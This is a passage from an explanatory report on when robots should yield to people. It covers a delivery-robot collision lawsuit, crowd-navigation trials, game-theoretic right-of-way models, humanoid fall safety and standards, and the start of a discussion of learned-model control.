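Van Buhler (2023), the responding police officer, reported that Perez waited for the robot to pass and then crossed behind it. The footage shows the robot abruptly reversing into her and continuing backwards as she fell. It then moved forward a few feet and reversed towards her again while she was on the ground. Jeffrey Nix, an analyst who reviewed the footage, wrote that the robot stopped before hitting her a second time. Van Buhler's wording is less clear on this point. The headline of *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*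 (Cortright, 2026) describes the robot as "repeatedly striking" her, which Nix's account contradicts.

Van Buhler recorded a cut about four inches long on her arm and her complaint of lower back pain. He classed the case as an information report with no crime. 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* reported that a man from Starship asked for her details so that he could offer the company's insurance information and "promo codes".

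Perez sued Starship in July 2026 for negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026), the complaint alleges that the robot's software and sensors were defective and that the company failed to yield the right of way to a pedestrian. It also names an unidentified remote operator, who allegedly either failed to intervene or steered the robot into Perez. Her lawyers say she suffered a spinal fracture and lifelong impairment, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). No court had ruled on the allegations when these reports appeared.

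The footage doesn't show why the robot reversed. It had backed up earlier, when a car tried to enter the garage, so it may have been designed to retreat from vehicles. But Van Buhler saw no car or other obstacle in front of it when it hit Perez. The video also doesn't show whether the robot's sensors detected her or whether anyone was steering it. Starship's records might contain this information.

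A rule about who goes first would not have helped Perez much, because she had already let the robot go first and it came back. She needed a robot that checked the space behind it before reversing. In a factory, that space would count as part of a truck's path, which is defined to include any area the truck sweeps in either direction.

A remote operator is a poor substitute for that check. If a robot reverses at 1 metre per second towards somebody half a metre behind it, the operator has half a second to notice and stop it, even with no delay on the video link. Arizona requires somebody to monitor or control a device so that it does not "unreasonably interfere" with other traffic. An operator can do this for a robot that is blocking a doorway, but can hardly prevent a collision that happens within a second.

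### Blocked pavements and uncounted complaints

A robot can also get in people's way without hitting anyone. One reader's comment on AZ Bike Law's *Doordash Dot and Polar Labs' Personal Delivery Device* complains that robots freeze or wait where they block narrow pavements for disabled pedestrians. This is only one comment, but the problem is plausible. Most walkers can step off the kerb to get round a stationary robot, while a wheelchair user may have to turn back. To yield to her, the robot has to move out of the way as well as stop. Accessibility advocates were among the opponents of Pennsylvania's law.

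Arizona's text partly addresses this by prohibiting robots from obstructing people as well as from failing to yield to them. Read literally, though, "yield to or not obstruct" could let a robot comply by doing only one of the two. The separate ban on unreasonable interference probably closes that gap, but a court would still have to decide how long a robot may reasonably stand on a pavement.

AZ Bike Law argues that delivery robots improve safety overall because they are much less likely to seriously injure someone than the cars that delivery drivers use. This is plausible for light, slow robots that replace car trips, but less obvious for a 250-kilogram device travelling at 19 kilometres per hour, or for trips that people would otherwise have made on foot.

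Nobody seems to have the data to settle the question of right of way. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a delivery robot weighing about 150 pounds bumped into a pedestrian, Gordon-Washington, and scratched her. She worried about children and people with limited mobility, and called around but could not find out which government agency tracked complaints. Cortright mentions a New Jersey cyclist who plans to sue because, he says, a robot hit him. Such cases reach the public through lawsuits and journalists, so they are weak evidence of how often robots hit people.

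The number of encounters is probably large. Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026) reports that Starship began delivering at George Mason University in 2019 and expanded to 67 campuses before announcing a change of focus in May 2026. Other companies' robots arrived on campuses that autumn. A state that already requires operators to apply for permission, as Pennsylvania does, could also require them to report every collision and the distance their robots travel, so that a collision rate could be calculated.

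## What goes wrong when a robot always gives way?

A robot that gives way to everyone may never reach its destination. In a dense crowd, its software may find no path that counts as safe. Where there is room to move, people may learn that the robot always stops, so they keep walking in front of it. Cautious braking means a robot arm completes fewer work cycles, but it can stop a mobile robot altogether, and a stopped robot may block the pavement.

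### Why a crowd leaves no safe path

A mobile robot's planner, the software that chooses its path, typically predicts where each person will walk and looks for a route that avoids all of them. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) describe the "freezing robot problem", in which the surroundings become so complex that the planner rates every route forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

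Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide meets two people walking side by side along a corridor 2.4 metres wide. Each person takes up 0.6 metres, leaving 0.4 metres between them and 0.4 metres on either side. The robot can't fit through any of these gaps, so a planner that predicts both people will keep walking straight finds no path. But if each person moves 0.2 metres towards the nearer wall, the middle gap grows to 0.8 metres and the robot can pass.

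Trautman and Krause concluded that freezing has little to do with the individual predictions or their uncertainty. More certain predictions would let the planner avoid a smaller area around each person. But in the corridor, even a perfect forecast of where both people would walk if the robot were not there would leave no gap. The planner finds no way through because it treats that forecast as fixed, whatever the robot does, although people who see a robot coming usually move over a little.

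The alternative is to forecast the robot and the people together. The method, called interacting Gaussian processes, starts by giving each person and the robot a range of possible paths, some more probable than others. It then considers combinations of paths. For every pair of travellers at every moment, it multiplies the probability of the combination by

1 − α·exp(−d/2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the method penalises closeness. When two travellers are far apart, the factor is close to 1 and changes nothing. When they are in the same spot, it falls to 1 − α, which nearly rules the combination out if α is close to 1. The robot follows its own part of the most probable combination and recalculates when new measurements arrive.

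In the corridor, the combination in which everyone goes straight scores close to zero. A combination in which both people step slightly aside scores much higher, because small sidesteps are common. The robot therefore heads for the middle, which shows the people where it is going and gives them a reason to move.

### The cafeteria trials

To test whether this works with real crowds, Trautman, Ma and colleagues sent a wheeled robot across 6 metres of a university cafeteria at lunchtime, between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, 2013). They attempted around 800 runs over about three months and completed 488. Signs at the doors warned of a robot and filming, but nobody told the diners how to behave.

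An operator walked nearby and stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither side was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The team counted these runs as unsafe. The last column of the table below is recalculated from the team's published counts to estimate how often each planner would have been unsafe if it had faced the same mix of crowd densities as the first planner.

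| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, same mix of densities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Models cooperation | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Models cooperation and likely destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |

After adjustment for crowd density, the best planner is about twice as safe as the first. The raw ratio is more than three, but the first planner met denser crowds. The improvement is still large, though it rests on only a handful of runs in the densest crowds, where every planner usually failed.

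The planner without a cooperation model tended to send the robot creeping along the walls to find free space, but the robot could not steer precisely enough to do that safely. The planner with the model sent the robot into the crowd, and people made room.

The team also tested a simple reactive planner that moved straight ahead at up to 0.3 metres per second and slowed or stopped whenever a collision was likely. It was never unsafe, but it did not move in thick crowds. It completed no run at a density above 0.55, on a scale where 1 meant a shoulder-to-shoulder crowd. Six people who took turns driving the robot by remote control never needed an emergency stop and outperformed the software at every density, so a skilled driver could get through the crowd.

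Cooperation also depended on people noticing the robot. Diners hardly noticed the first version, which was a camera and a laptop at about waist height. The team gave it a bulkier body, a tablet for a face and a sun hat, and people responded well. When something blocked the robot's way, the cooperative planner kept it turning on the spot to look for a gap. One diner worked this out and moved around with the robot to stay in front of it.

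### A reason to wait

The diner was playing, but somebody in a hurry could use the same knowledge to save time. Suppose a person and a robot reach a doorway together. If she waits, the delay costs her T. If she goes first and the robot yields, she loses nothing. If it doesn't yield, they collide, which costs her C. Let q be the chance that the robot doesn't yield. Going first then costs her qC on average, so it pays whenever

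q < T/C

With T = 2 and C = 10,000, the threshold is 1 in 5,000. A robot that refused to yield slightly more often than that would give a calculating person a reason to wait, but safety rules are meant to remove even that small chance. If 60 people an hour stepped in front of the robot, it would refuse to yield about once every 83 hours at the threshold rate. By comparison, PL d, the grade for person detection on trucks, allows at most one dangerous failure in about 114 years.

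Game theorists call this kind of contest "chicken", after the dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Millard-Ball used it to analyse encounters between pedestrians and self-driving cars in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). An earlier summary of the work, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), points out that people on foot usually yield to cars today, even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. They don't have that worry with a self-driving car, so they can cross "with impunity" as long as the car has room to brake.

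That condition limits the advantage. The truck in the earlier example needs 1.43 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second, so stepping out any closer than that is still dangerous. Someone who works beside such trucks every day could learn roughly what that distance is, and might then step out with little room to spare.

Millard-Ball regards the outcome as mixed. Cars would move slowly through dense city centres, and some trips would shift to walking and cycling. City planners could respond by fencing pedestrians in and enforcing jaywalking rules, or by giving pedestrians more of the street. A delivery robot that people can safely ignore mainly inconveniences its owner and whoever is waiting for the delivery.

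Fox, Camara, Markkula and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, modelled the contest as a series of moves in which a vehicle and a pedestrian approach the same crossing point over a grid of squares. At each turn, both simultaneously choose whether to advance one square or two. Each turn carries a penalty for lost time, and arriving together carries a far larger one. The researchers worked backwards from the crossing point to find the best choice at every position. They found that if position is the only signal of intent, the best strategy for each side includes some chance of a collision.

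This does not prove that a warehouse robot has to hit people occasionally. In the model, neither party can stop, because both always move forward by at least one square. A real robot can stop, flash a light or steer aside. But the simpler argument still holds, because someone who knows the robot will always stop for her has no selfish reason to wait.

### Penalties milder than a collision

The robot could also deter people from pushing in front of it with a penalty milder than a collision. If the size of the penalty is P, the robot would have to impose it with a probability of at least T/P. With T still at 2, a penalty of 20 would have to follow at least one time in ten.

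Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, consider deliberate collisions unethical, so they chose to explore making an overassertive pedestrian uncomfortable by driving too close to her. They also mention horns and jets of water as options under debate. They use the anthropologist Edward Hall's zones, in which a person's "personal" space extends from 0.45 to 1.2 metres.

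A robot's speed determines whether it could do this safely. With the braking figures used earlier for trucks, a robot moving at 0.3 metres per second stops within 11 centimetres, so it could enter somebody's personal space and still stop before touching her. At 1.5 metres per second, its stopping distance is longer than the zone is deep, so by the time it was close enough to make her uncomfortable, it could no longer stop before reaching her.

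The law is a further obstacle. Camara and Fox warn that a court might treat a programmed collision as premeditated, and that it is unclear whether even small, deliberate unpleasantness towards the public is legal. Engineers have hardly any precedent for designing a civilian machine to make bystanders worse off on purpose.

No one has a reliable value for C, which measures how bad a collision is compared with losing time. Camara and Fox describe laboratory experiments in which pairs of people walked towards each other and negotiated who would pass first. Only 11 per cent of their actions departed from the model's best strategy, but the fitted value of C was only about three seconds of lost time. In virtual reality, with a simulated vehicle approaching, it was close to infinite. If yielding means a two-second wait, the vehicle would have to refuse to yield two times in three under the laboratory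 value, but hardly ever under the virtual-reality value. Camara and Fox think the laboratory walkers, who knew that they were safe and that researchers were watching, treated the task as a competition.

### Asking for the lift

People are also less selfish than the game assumes. In an online study, Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, showed 335 people a video of a humanoid delivery robot arriving at a lift too small for both the robot and the participant. They asked participants to imagine being in a hurry and carrying heavy shopping. Anyone who let the robot go first then had to wait 30 seconds in front of the screen.

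Before the robot made any request, an average of about 38 per cent of people said they would let it take the lift. At least a third said so in every group, even among people who had read that the robot would give priority to humans. A purely self-interested player would never have yielded, because the robot posed no threat. These are stated intentions, though, and people who actually had shopping with them might be less generous.

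In a second round, the robot asked for priority and explained that the food was getting cold. Some participants heard a polite appeal ("Would you please let me go first?") and others a command ("Let me go first!"). The average share willing to wait rose to about 64 per cent. The order of the rounds could explain part of the rise, since everyone saw the silent robot first.

The command and the polite request did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded overall. But participants found the command less polite, trusted the robot less after it and were more irritated. The best combination was a polite request from a robot that people had been told would be dominant. People found a robot much less acceptable if it entered first after they had read that it would wait.

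Babel and colleagues suggest that the public may need to see service robots as equals, at least when the robot is carrying something urgent such as medication. This seems unnecessary, because a patient's need for the medicine is an equally good reason to let the robot go first even if it is just a motorised trolley. In their study, most participants described the robot as a machine, an assistant or a tool, and many of them still let it have the lift.

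### Assertive timing at a doorway

A robot can also use timing and movement to claim the right of way while still stopping for anyone who comes too close. In the doctoral thesis *Autonomy, Social Agency, and the Integration of Human and Robot Environments* (Simon Fraser University), Thomas (2019) tested this at an ordinary doorway 97 centimetres wide.

The party nearer the door was meant to go first. When the robot found a person or another robot in its way, it backed up 15 centimetres and stopped, to show that it had noticed them. It then waited 2 seconds if it was due to go first, or 8 seconds if it was not. If the other party advanced during the wait, the robot retreated and turned aside. Otherwise it moved forward, but stopped if anyone came within 35 centimetres. If the person stayed put, the robot waited again and eventually backed away.

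Two robots running this program met at the door in 44 valid trials. The intended robot won every time, on the first attempt in 40 of them.

Thomas then tried it with 20 people, mostly students. Each completed five trials and met the robot twice per trial, once when the person was nearer the door and once when the robot was. The study found a link between accepting the robot socially, accepting its right of way and getting through the door efficiently. It could not easily show which caused the others, because people who already like robots may be more willing to step aside for them.

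Vaughan and Thomas (2019), in *Right of Way, Assertiveness and Social Recognition in Human-Robot Doorway Interaction*, followed this with a more communicative and assertive version. It polarised people. Some returned the robot's courtesy by letting it through when its turn came, while others did not. Thomas named the reaction "Agency Alienation". An average satisfaction score would hide this split, and in a workplace the people who dislike the robot would have to meet it every day.

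The doorway robot shows that a robot can be assertive without threatening anyone. When a robot is already standing in a doorway, a person gains nothing by walking into it and usually gives way. Occasionally neither yields, so the robot eventually has to back away.

### Signals in a working warehouse

Many of these stand-offs arise because neither the person nor the robot can tell what the other is about to do. Trautman and colleagues noticed that a stopped robot is hard to interpret because it might be switched off or waiting for someone to pass. Early, smooth braking is easier to interpret than a sudden stop. Car-style turn signals do not reliably help, because people do not readily understand them on a robot in a hallway.

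In *The ILIAD Safety Stack*, Molina, Mannucci and colleagues tried another signal on an automated forklift in a Swedish food warehouse. A projector on the forklift drew an arrow on the floor to show where the forklift was steering. The forklift drove a route of about 100 metres among working staff five times in each of three configurations, at a top speed of 0.3 metres per second.

| Configuration | Runs completed | Median speed | Scanner-triggered slowdowns or stops per minute |
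|---|---|---|---|
| Safety scanner only | 4 of 5 | 0.25 m/s | 0.21 |
| Scanner and human-aware planning | 3 of 5 | 0.22 m/s | 0.27 |
| Scanner, planning and floor arrow | 5 of 5 | 0.25 m/s | 0.18 |

The human-aware planning slowed the truck near people and used routes that followed their usual movements. With this planning, one run ended because the truck got stuck and another because the truck was disrupting the warehouse's work. With the scanner alone, somebody had to press the emergency button once.

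Four workers rated the truck's communication and reliability more highly when the arrow was on, but they did not feel noticeably safer. The data hardly support Molina and colleagues' suggestion that the arrow may explain the lower number of stops. The stop rate with the arrow ranged from zero to 0.6 a minute between runs, and its average was higher than with the scanner alone.

The trial also casts doubt on the team's premise that stopping for everything is "safe yet highly inefficient", because the truck that simply stopped was as fast as any other. Stopping probably made little difference because the truck was slow anyway and the warehouse was not very crowded. Before paying for a more sophisticated planner, a site could measure how often its robots stop and for how long.

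### Taking turns and keeping apart

At a busy doorway, a robot that always gives way can wait a long time even if everyone is perfectly polite. Suppose it needs a gap of g seconds to get through and people arrive at random, λ of them per second on average. Its average wait is

(e^(λg) − λg − 1) / λ

A robot that needs a 5-second gap waits on average under 4 seconds when 12 people a minute pass through, 17 seconds when 30 do, and almost two and a half minutes when 60 do.

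Taking turns would remove most of that delay. A robot that went after every tenth person would wait about ten seconds at the busiest of these doorways. While it crossed, about five people would arrive and wait two or three seconds each. The rule would need a clear signal, and the robot would still have to stop for anyone who ignored it. It would also work less well with more robots. People wouldn't notice one robot an hour, but at one a minute they would start to feel they were queueing for the machines.

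When robots and people keep to separate lanes, neither has to yield. After four days of recording in the Swedish warehouse, the forklift's software learned some unwritten traffic rules, including keeping right in a narrow corridor and circling one set of shelves clockwise. A robot that follows such rules meets fewer people head-on, even without barriers. Physical barriers are more reliable, but they take floor space away from people.

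### The case against assertive robots

A threat deters only people who notice it. Someone who is looking at a phone or cannot see the robot will walk in front of it whatever its reputation. If robots did refuse to yield one time in 5,000, they would mostly hit people who had not noticed them, because anyone who understood the risk would have waited.

The threat would also be a bad way to decide who goes first because it would affect frail people most. In the model by Fox and colleagues, the party with more to lose from a collision yields more often. Camara and Fox note that buying a heavy car can therefore be rational, since others then get out of the way. By the same logic, a warehouse could speed up its deliveries by choosing heavier robots, and an older worker would wait for them more often than a young one.

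Planning for cooperation is less objectionable, but it carries the same risk to a lesser degree. The robot in the corridor heads for a gap that has not opened yet. If one of the two people has her back turned, the gap never opens, and only a protective stop that does not depend on the planner's predictions will keep the robot from hitting her. A robot should therefore be assertive only in its choice of route, timing and signals, and its stopping distance has to stay the same for everyone.

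Even within that limit, a robot should have a reason for going first. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* describes a robot that goes ahead of people during an evacuation to open doors for them, which it could not do if it let everyone pass first.

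## What should a robot do when stopping is itself dangerous?

If a robot could hurt someone by stopping, it should first move to a safe state, meaning a posture and place in which it can't harm anyone even without power. For a two-legged robot, that might mean sitting down. The stop rules for arms and trucks seldom need this step. Both stay where they are once their brakes close, so engineers can usually treat them as safe without power.

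### Where cutting the power fails

A humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so it can fall if they stop. Prather and Keller (2025) warn in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* that engineers must assume it is also unstable with its joints locked, much as a person frozen in mid-stride would topple over. Their report comes from a study group at IEEE, an engineers' association.

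A robot that stops may also drop its load. A suction gripper, for example, lets go when its pump stops. An ISO technical report on grippers says that losing power should not make a gripper drop what it is holding. On a fixed arm, a designer can prevent this by using springs to hold the gripper's fingers closed. On a humanoid, a firm grip is not enough, because the robot may fall over while holding the load.

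The third problem is where the robot stops. Prather and Keller note that robots moving around a building can unintentionally block the routes people use to enter and leave. A truck that stops in front of a fire exit may trap everyone behind it, even if it is harmless to the person beside it. During an evacuation, the truck would do better to drive slowly out of the way, provided its scanner still works.

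Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping a physical action halfway can create risks of its own. The article advises engineers to agree on approved "exit states" before a robot starts work, then test the robot by withdrawing its permission to act at random moments and comparing what it does with the plan. Random timing matters because a robot that stops safely between tasks may not do so while lifting a crate.

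### From a power cut to a planned retreat

Prather and Keller suggest classifying robots by what they do after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. The last column below is an inference from their descriptions.

| Level | What the robot does | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to every part at once | Nothing |
| 1 | Brakes to take energy out of the movement | Brakes |
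| 2 | Curls up, whatever is around it | Motors and their control |
| 3 | Checks its surroundings and moves to a safe state | Motors, sensors and planning software |
| 4 | Always moves in such a way that a failure would not endanger anyone nearby | Nothing after the failure |

The response becomes gentler from level 0 to level 3, but it depends on more of the robot still working. A simple power cut works even if the software has crashed. A robot that has to sit down needs its balance software, which may be the part that failed. It also needs electricity, so the report adds a variant of level 3 in which the joints keep enough power to finish the movement after the main source fails.

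Level 4 avoids this dependence. The report's example is a robot that always holds itself so that it would collapse away from the nearest person if the power failed. This would be difficult with people on both sides, and probably also when the robot is carrying a heavy box. A practical robot might combine levels, sitting down if it can and braking otherwise.

An emergency stop could also surprise the person who pressed the button if the robot bends its knees and lowers itself towards the floor when she expects it to freeze. European Union law already requires emergency stops to trigger protective movements where necessary, which seems to allow this. But staff would need to know that the robot will move, and the robot would have to avoid lowering itself onto anyone who had just fallen in front of it.

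### How much energy a fall releases

Agility Robotics, an American company, makes a humanoid called Digit. Its newest model, Digit 5, weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). The energy released when a robot topples is roughly

E = mgh

where m is its mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and h is how far its centre of mass drops. The table treats each robot as a stiff, uniform pole that pivots at the feet, so h is half its height. The top of a pole of length L then lands at a speed of √(3gL). The figures for the average humanoid come from Prather and Keller.

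| | Average humanoid | Digit 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 66 kg | 129 kg |
| Height | 1.63 m | 1.81 m |
| Energy released | about 530 J | about 1,150 J |
| Speed of the head on landing | 6.9 m/s | 7.3 m/s |

The contact limits for robot arms allow far less energy. In the spring model used earlier, the 280-newton limit for a passing blow to the chest corresponds to about 1.6 joules stored in the tissue. A person under a falling Digit 5 would absorb only part of the 1,150 joules, since the robot would also hit the floor and its joints would bend, but even one per cent would be about seven times the limit.

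Sitting down helps because it lowers the centre of mass. If Digit 5 folded to half its height, a fall would release half the energy and reach half as far. A pole as tall as the robot takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the floor from a lean of 5 degrees. That may be long enough for an alert person to step aside, but not for someone kneeling with her back to the robot.

### Digit behind barriers

Agility Robotics learned about this problem partly from its own robots. Its third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell over if it lost communication with the controller. A fixed arm could have closed its brakes after the same failure.

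Agility next put a safety controller inside the robot to step in if the main control system made a mistake. This controller met performance level (PL) d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. The company also added a category 1 stop, which cuts the power only once the robot has stopped. This lets Digit halt gently without falling, as heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains.

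Agility decided that this still didn't protect people nearby well enough, so it kept every Digit at customers' sites behind physical barriers. With the barriers in place, a fall was a problem for the robot's owner but not for the staff. However, the barriers take up a lot of floor space. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, says that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs a "10-by-20" plexiglass enclosure. If he meant feet, the 150 enclosures would cover about 2,800 square metres.

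### What Digit 5 does when somebody comes near

Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 as a robot for "cooperatively safe" work (*Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, 2026). A cooperatively safe robot can share a space with people, at a safe distance, without barriers. This is a more modest aim than collaborative safety, which lets a person and a robot touch the same object at the same time (Tech Briefs, *Safety in Motion*).

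Digit 5 uses AI and several kinds of sensor to detect people, and it can respond by moving out of their way, stopping or sitting down. It also gives visual and audible signals when it is about to move, which could help people tell whether a still robot is waiting or switched off.

Agility has explained only in general terms how the robot chooses a response. Its chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said the choice varies "depending on exactly what sort of human presence is detected" (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). In the company's promotional video, Digit 5 drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. It may stand still if somebody is only passing. This suggests that a sudden or close approach makes it kneel, but neither Claims Journal nor 智东西 gives the distances or speeds at which the robot switches responses.

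A walking robot can keep the aisle open by moving aside, but it may trip. If it stands still, its behavior is predictable, but it has to keep balancing. Sitting is probably the safest of the three for someone nearby, but it takes time and leaves a 129-kilogram robot on the floor, which few people could drag away from an exit.

The longer a robot takes to sit down, the earlier it has to start. Suppose Digit 5 needs 2 seconds (an assumed figure) and a person walks towards it at the standard 1.6 metres per second. She covers 3.2 metres while it sits. A falling robot could reach her within 1.81 metres, so Digit would have to start sitting when she was about 5 metres away. A circle of that radius covers about 79 square metres, four times the area of Diez's enclosure. Other robots can use that floor when nobody is there, so removing the barriers may still save space, but perhaps not in a crowded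 aisle.

Someone who comes round a corner 2 metres from a robot would almost immediately be close enough for it to hit her if it fell. The robot's own sensors can't detect her before she rounds the corner. Agility has since formed a partnership with FORT Robotics, a safety equipment company, to extend detection beyond those sensors. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, also describes a handheld pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot.

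### The separate safety controller

Digit 5 has an independent controller for safe motion. According to 智东西, it triggers graded protective responses when the robot detects a person within a dangerous range. Its task is harder than that of the packing arm's safety function because it can't just remove power from a standing robot. It must either keep the robot balanced itself or rely on software that does.

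The controller also depends on a system that detects people, because it won't respond to a person that system misses. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips, says Agility is building NVIDIA's hardware and safety software into Digit's system for detecting people. Whether a learned model should be trusted with that task is a separate question.

For now, Digit 5's safety around people is only Agility's claim. 智东西 expects early access in the first half of 2027 and commercial sales from the end of the year, while Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Launches Digit 5*, puts early access in mid-2027. Agility reports more than $300 million in orders, but these depend on the robot meeting its specifications and delivery dates, so customers have some leverage if it does not work as promised.

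Earlier Digits have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. This is useful evidence about whether the robots can do the work, but barriers kept people away, so it shows very little about how a Digit behaves when someone walks up to it.

### Why the existing standards leave these robots out

No international standard exists yet for industrial robots that balance actively, so buyers can't ask for a certificate of conformity to one. According to BSI's proposal for such a standard, *ISO/NP 25785-1*, the standard for driverless trucks (ISO 3691-4) excludes these robots, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites.

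The American standard R15.08-1 does not exclude legged robots. It requires a mobile robot to remain stable while travelling, but Prather and Keller found that it covers only one cause of instability, a load that is too heavy or too far from the base. A humanoid could satisfy that requirement and still fall over after a push.

The draft ISO 25785-1 would cover balancing industrial robots, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It would apply only where the public is excluded or has restricted access. It would not cover robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, such as a humanoid steered remotely the whole time. A second part, for integrators, is to follow.

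In June 2026, ISO listed the draft at stage 30.20, which means the committee had begun consulting on it. A wider round of comments and voting comes next, then final approval. Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the project began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule. That points to publication around mid-2028, at least six months after Digit 5 is due to go on sale. Until then, makers and buyers will have to rely on their own risk assessments.

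Agility is helping to write both the ISO standard and an American technical report on the same kind of robot. It probably has more practical experience than most of the committee, but it also has a commercial interest in the rules. Novanta says the group wants to specify safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This leaves room for better designs, but it works only if somebody can measure the outcomes.

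### Nobody has an agreed test for balance

Prather and Keller identify three main gaps. There are no agreed measures of stability for robots that balance actively, no standard tests of balance under realistic conditions, and no accepted way to fit balance into the usual grades of reliability.

The last gap, and the hardest to close, is estimating how often a humanoid will fail dangerously. For a simple circuit, engineers can estimate this rate from the failure rates of its parts. But a humanoid can fall while every part is working, because someone bumped into it hard or the floor was wet. The report therefore recommends also measuring how often a behaviour succeeds under given conditions. It cites the car industry, which already analyses hazards that arise without any malfunction.

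Gathering the evidence from operating hours alone would take a long time. PL d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. Even if no Digit had fallen in 65,000 hours, we could say with 95 per cent confidence only that falls happen less than once in about 22,000 hours. Showing that they happen less than once in a million hours would take three million hours without a fall. A fleet of 150 robots, each working 20 hours a day, would need 1,000 days, and a major software update might restart the count. The comparison is somewhat unfair because most falls would happen with nobody in reach, but it shows why the field needs laboratory tests.

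Such tests could involve pushing a standing robot, making it carry a load over uneven ground, or knocking it over to see how it lands. Prather and Keller concede that tests can't cover every combination of task, floor and disturbance, and that good results don't prove a robot will do as well at work.

The two main safety methods for robot arms do not transfer easily to humanoids, according to the report. Under speed and separation monitoring (SSM), the zone around the robot would have to include the area it could fall into. One example is a circle with a radius equal to the robot's height, stretched in the direction of travel. When a person came near, the robot would keep both feet on the ground and move into a pose from which it would fall away from them. Power and force limiting (PFL) is further from being usable, because nobody knows what contact limits would suit a whole humanoid body.

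### Should people simply keep away?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, advised people in a 2025 essay to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot. He warned that the energy it uses to keep its balance can injure someone nearby if the robot falls. That distance is not excessive for Digit 5, because it leaves 1.2 metres beyond the reach of a fall, which a person walking towards the robot would cover in about three quarters of a second.

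Some industry statements support him. Before Digit 5 appeared, Melonee Wise, speaking for Agility Robotics, told Tech Briefs that there were "zero" cooperatively safe humanoids. Agility argues that companies whose demonstration robots bump into bystanders have not made safety a priority. The criticism is fair, but Agility also benefits from it because it markets its robots as safe.

Makers reply that the robot can take over keeping people safe. A humanoid maker interviewed in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* said that a robot must recognise an approaching person and switch off parts of itself, and that the company had solved this hard problem. Digit 5 may justify such confidence, but a promotional video is weak evidence for it. Prather and Keller, who take a middle position, want companies to keep gaining experience with humanoids around people while the standards develop, and suggest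 padding, airbags and lower centres of gravity to make falls less harmful.

Brooks and Agility both want a gap between people and walking robots, but they differ over who has to maintain it. Under Brooks's advice, a worker has to notice the robot and stay away, which is difficult if it walks up behind her. Agility's approach lets her go where she likes, and the robot has to reach a safe state before she arrives. Agility's approach is better if the robot can do this reliably. Buyers could ask for evidence, such as how long the robot takes to sit down and whether it stays put if the power fails halfway.

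They could also ask whether the job needs legs. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar wheeled robots. On a flat warehouse floor, a two-armed robot with a wide, heavy wheeled base could do much of the same work, and it would stay upright if someone cut the power.

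## Can a robot run by a learned model be relied on to yield?

People can't rely on a robot run by a learned model to yield unless a separate safety function makes it stop. Learned models can now detect people and halt a robot for them, and engineers can add filters that adjust a model's commands to steer the robot away from obstacles. Neither method has yet shown the reliability that standards require of a light curtain or a laser scanner.

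### From an instruction to a movement

A conventional robot arm follows a program that somebody wrote for one task. A vision-language-action model (VLA) instead learns from examples which robot movements go with which camera images and instructions. Many times a second, it outputs the next small movement of the arm and gripper.

For longer jobs, developers use a planning model to direct the VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes this setup in the models Google DeepMind released in July 2026. The planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, analyzes video from the robot's cameras, works out the steps of a task, sends each step to the VLA and checks whether the step succeeded. A task may last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. In one example, someone asks Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, to "put the watering can into the green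 bin in the bottom shelf". The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts it in place.

The planning model outputs only text, according to its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). It acts by calling tools, which are functions a developer has given it, such as the VLA, a navigation system or a stop command. To stop the robot for a person, the model writes a request that other software must carry out.

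### Where the yielding can happen

Suppose a humanoid robot is reaching into a bin when a worker puts her hand into it. The learned models might recognise the hand and stop the robot. A safety filter, which checks each movement the models propose, might block the one that would hit her. Or an independent safety function might stop the robot because a sensor detected her, regardless of what the models and the filter were doing.

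| Where the yielding happens | What has to work | Can an instruction to the robot affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model | Recognising the person and choosing to stop | Yes |
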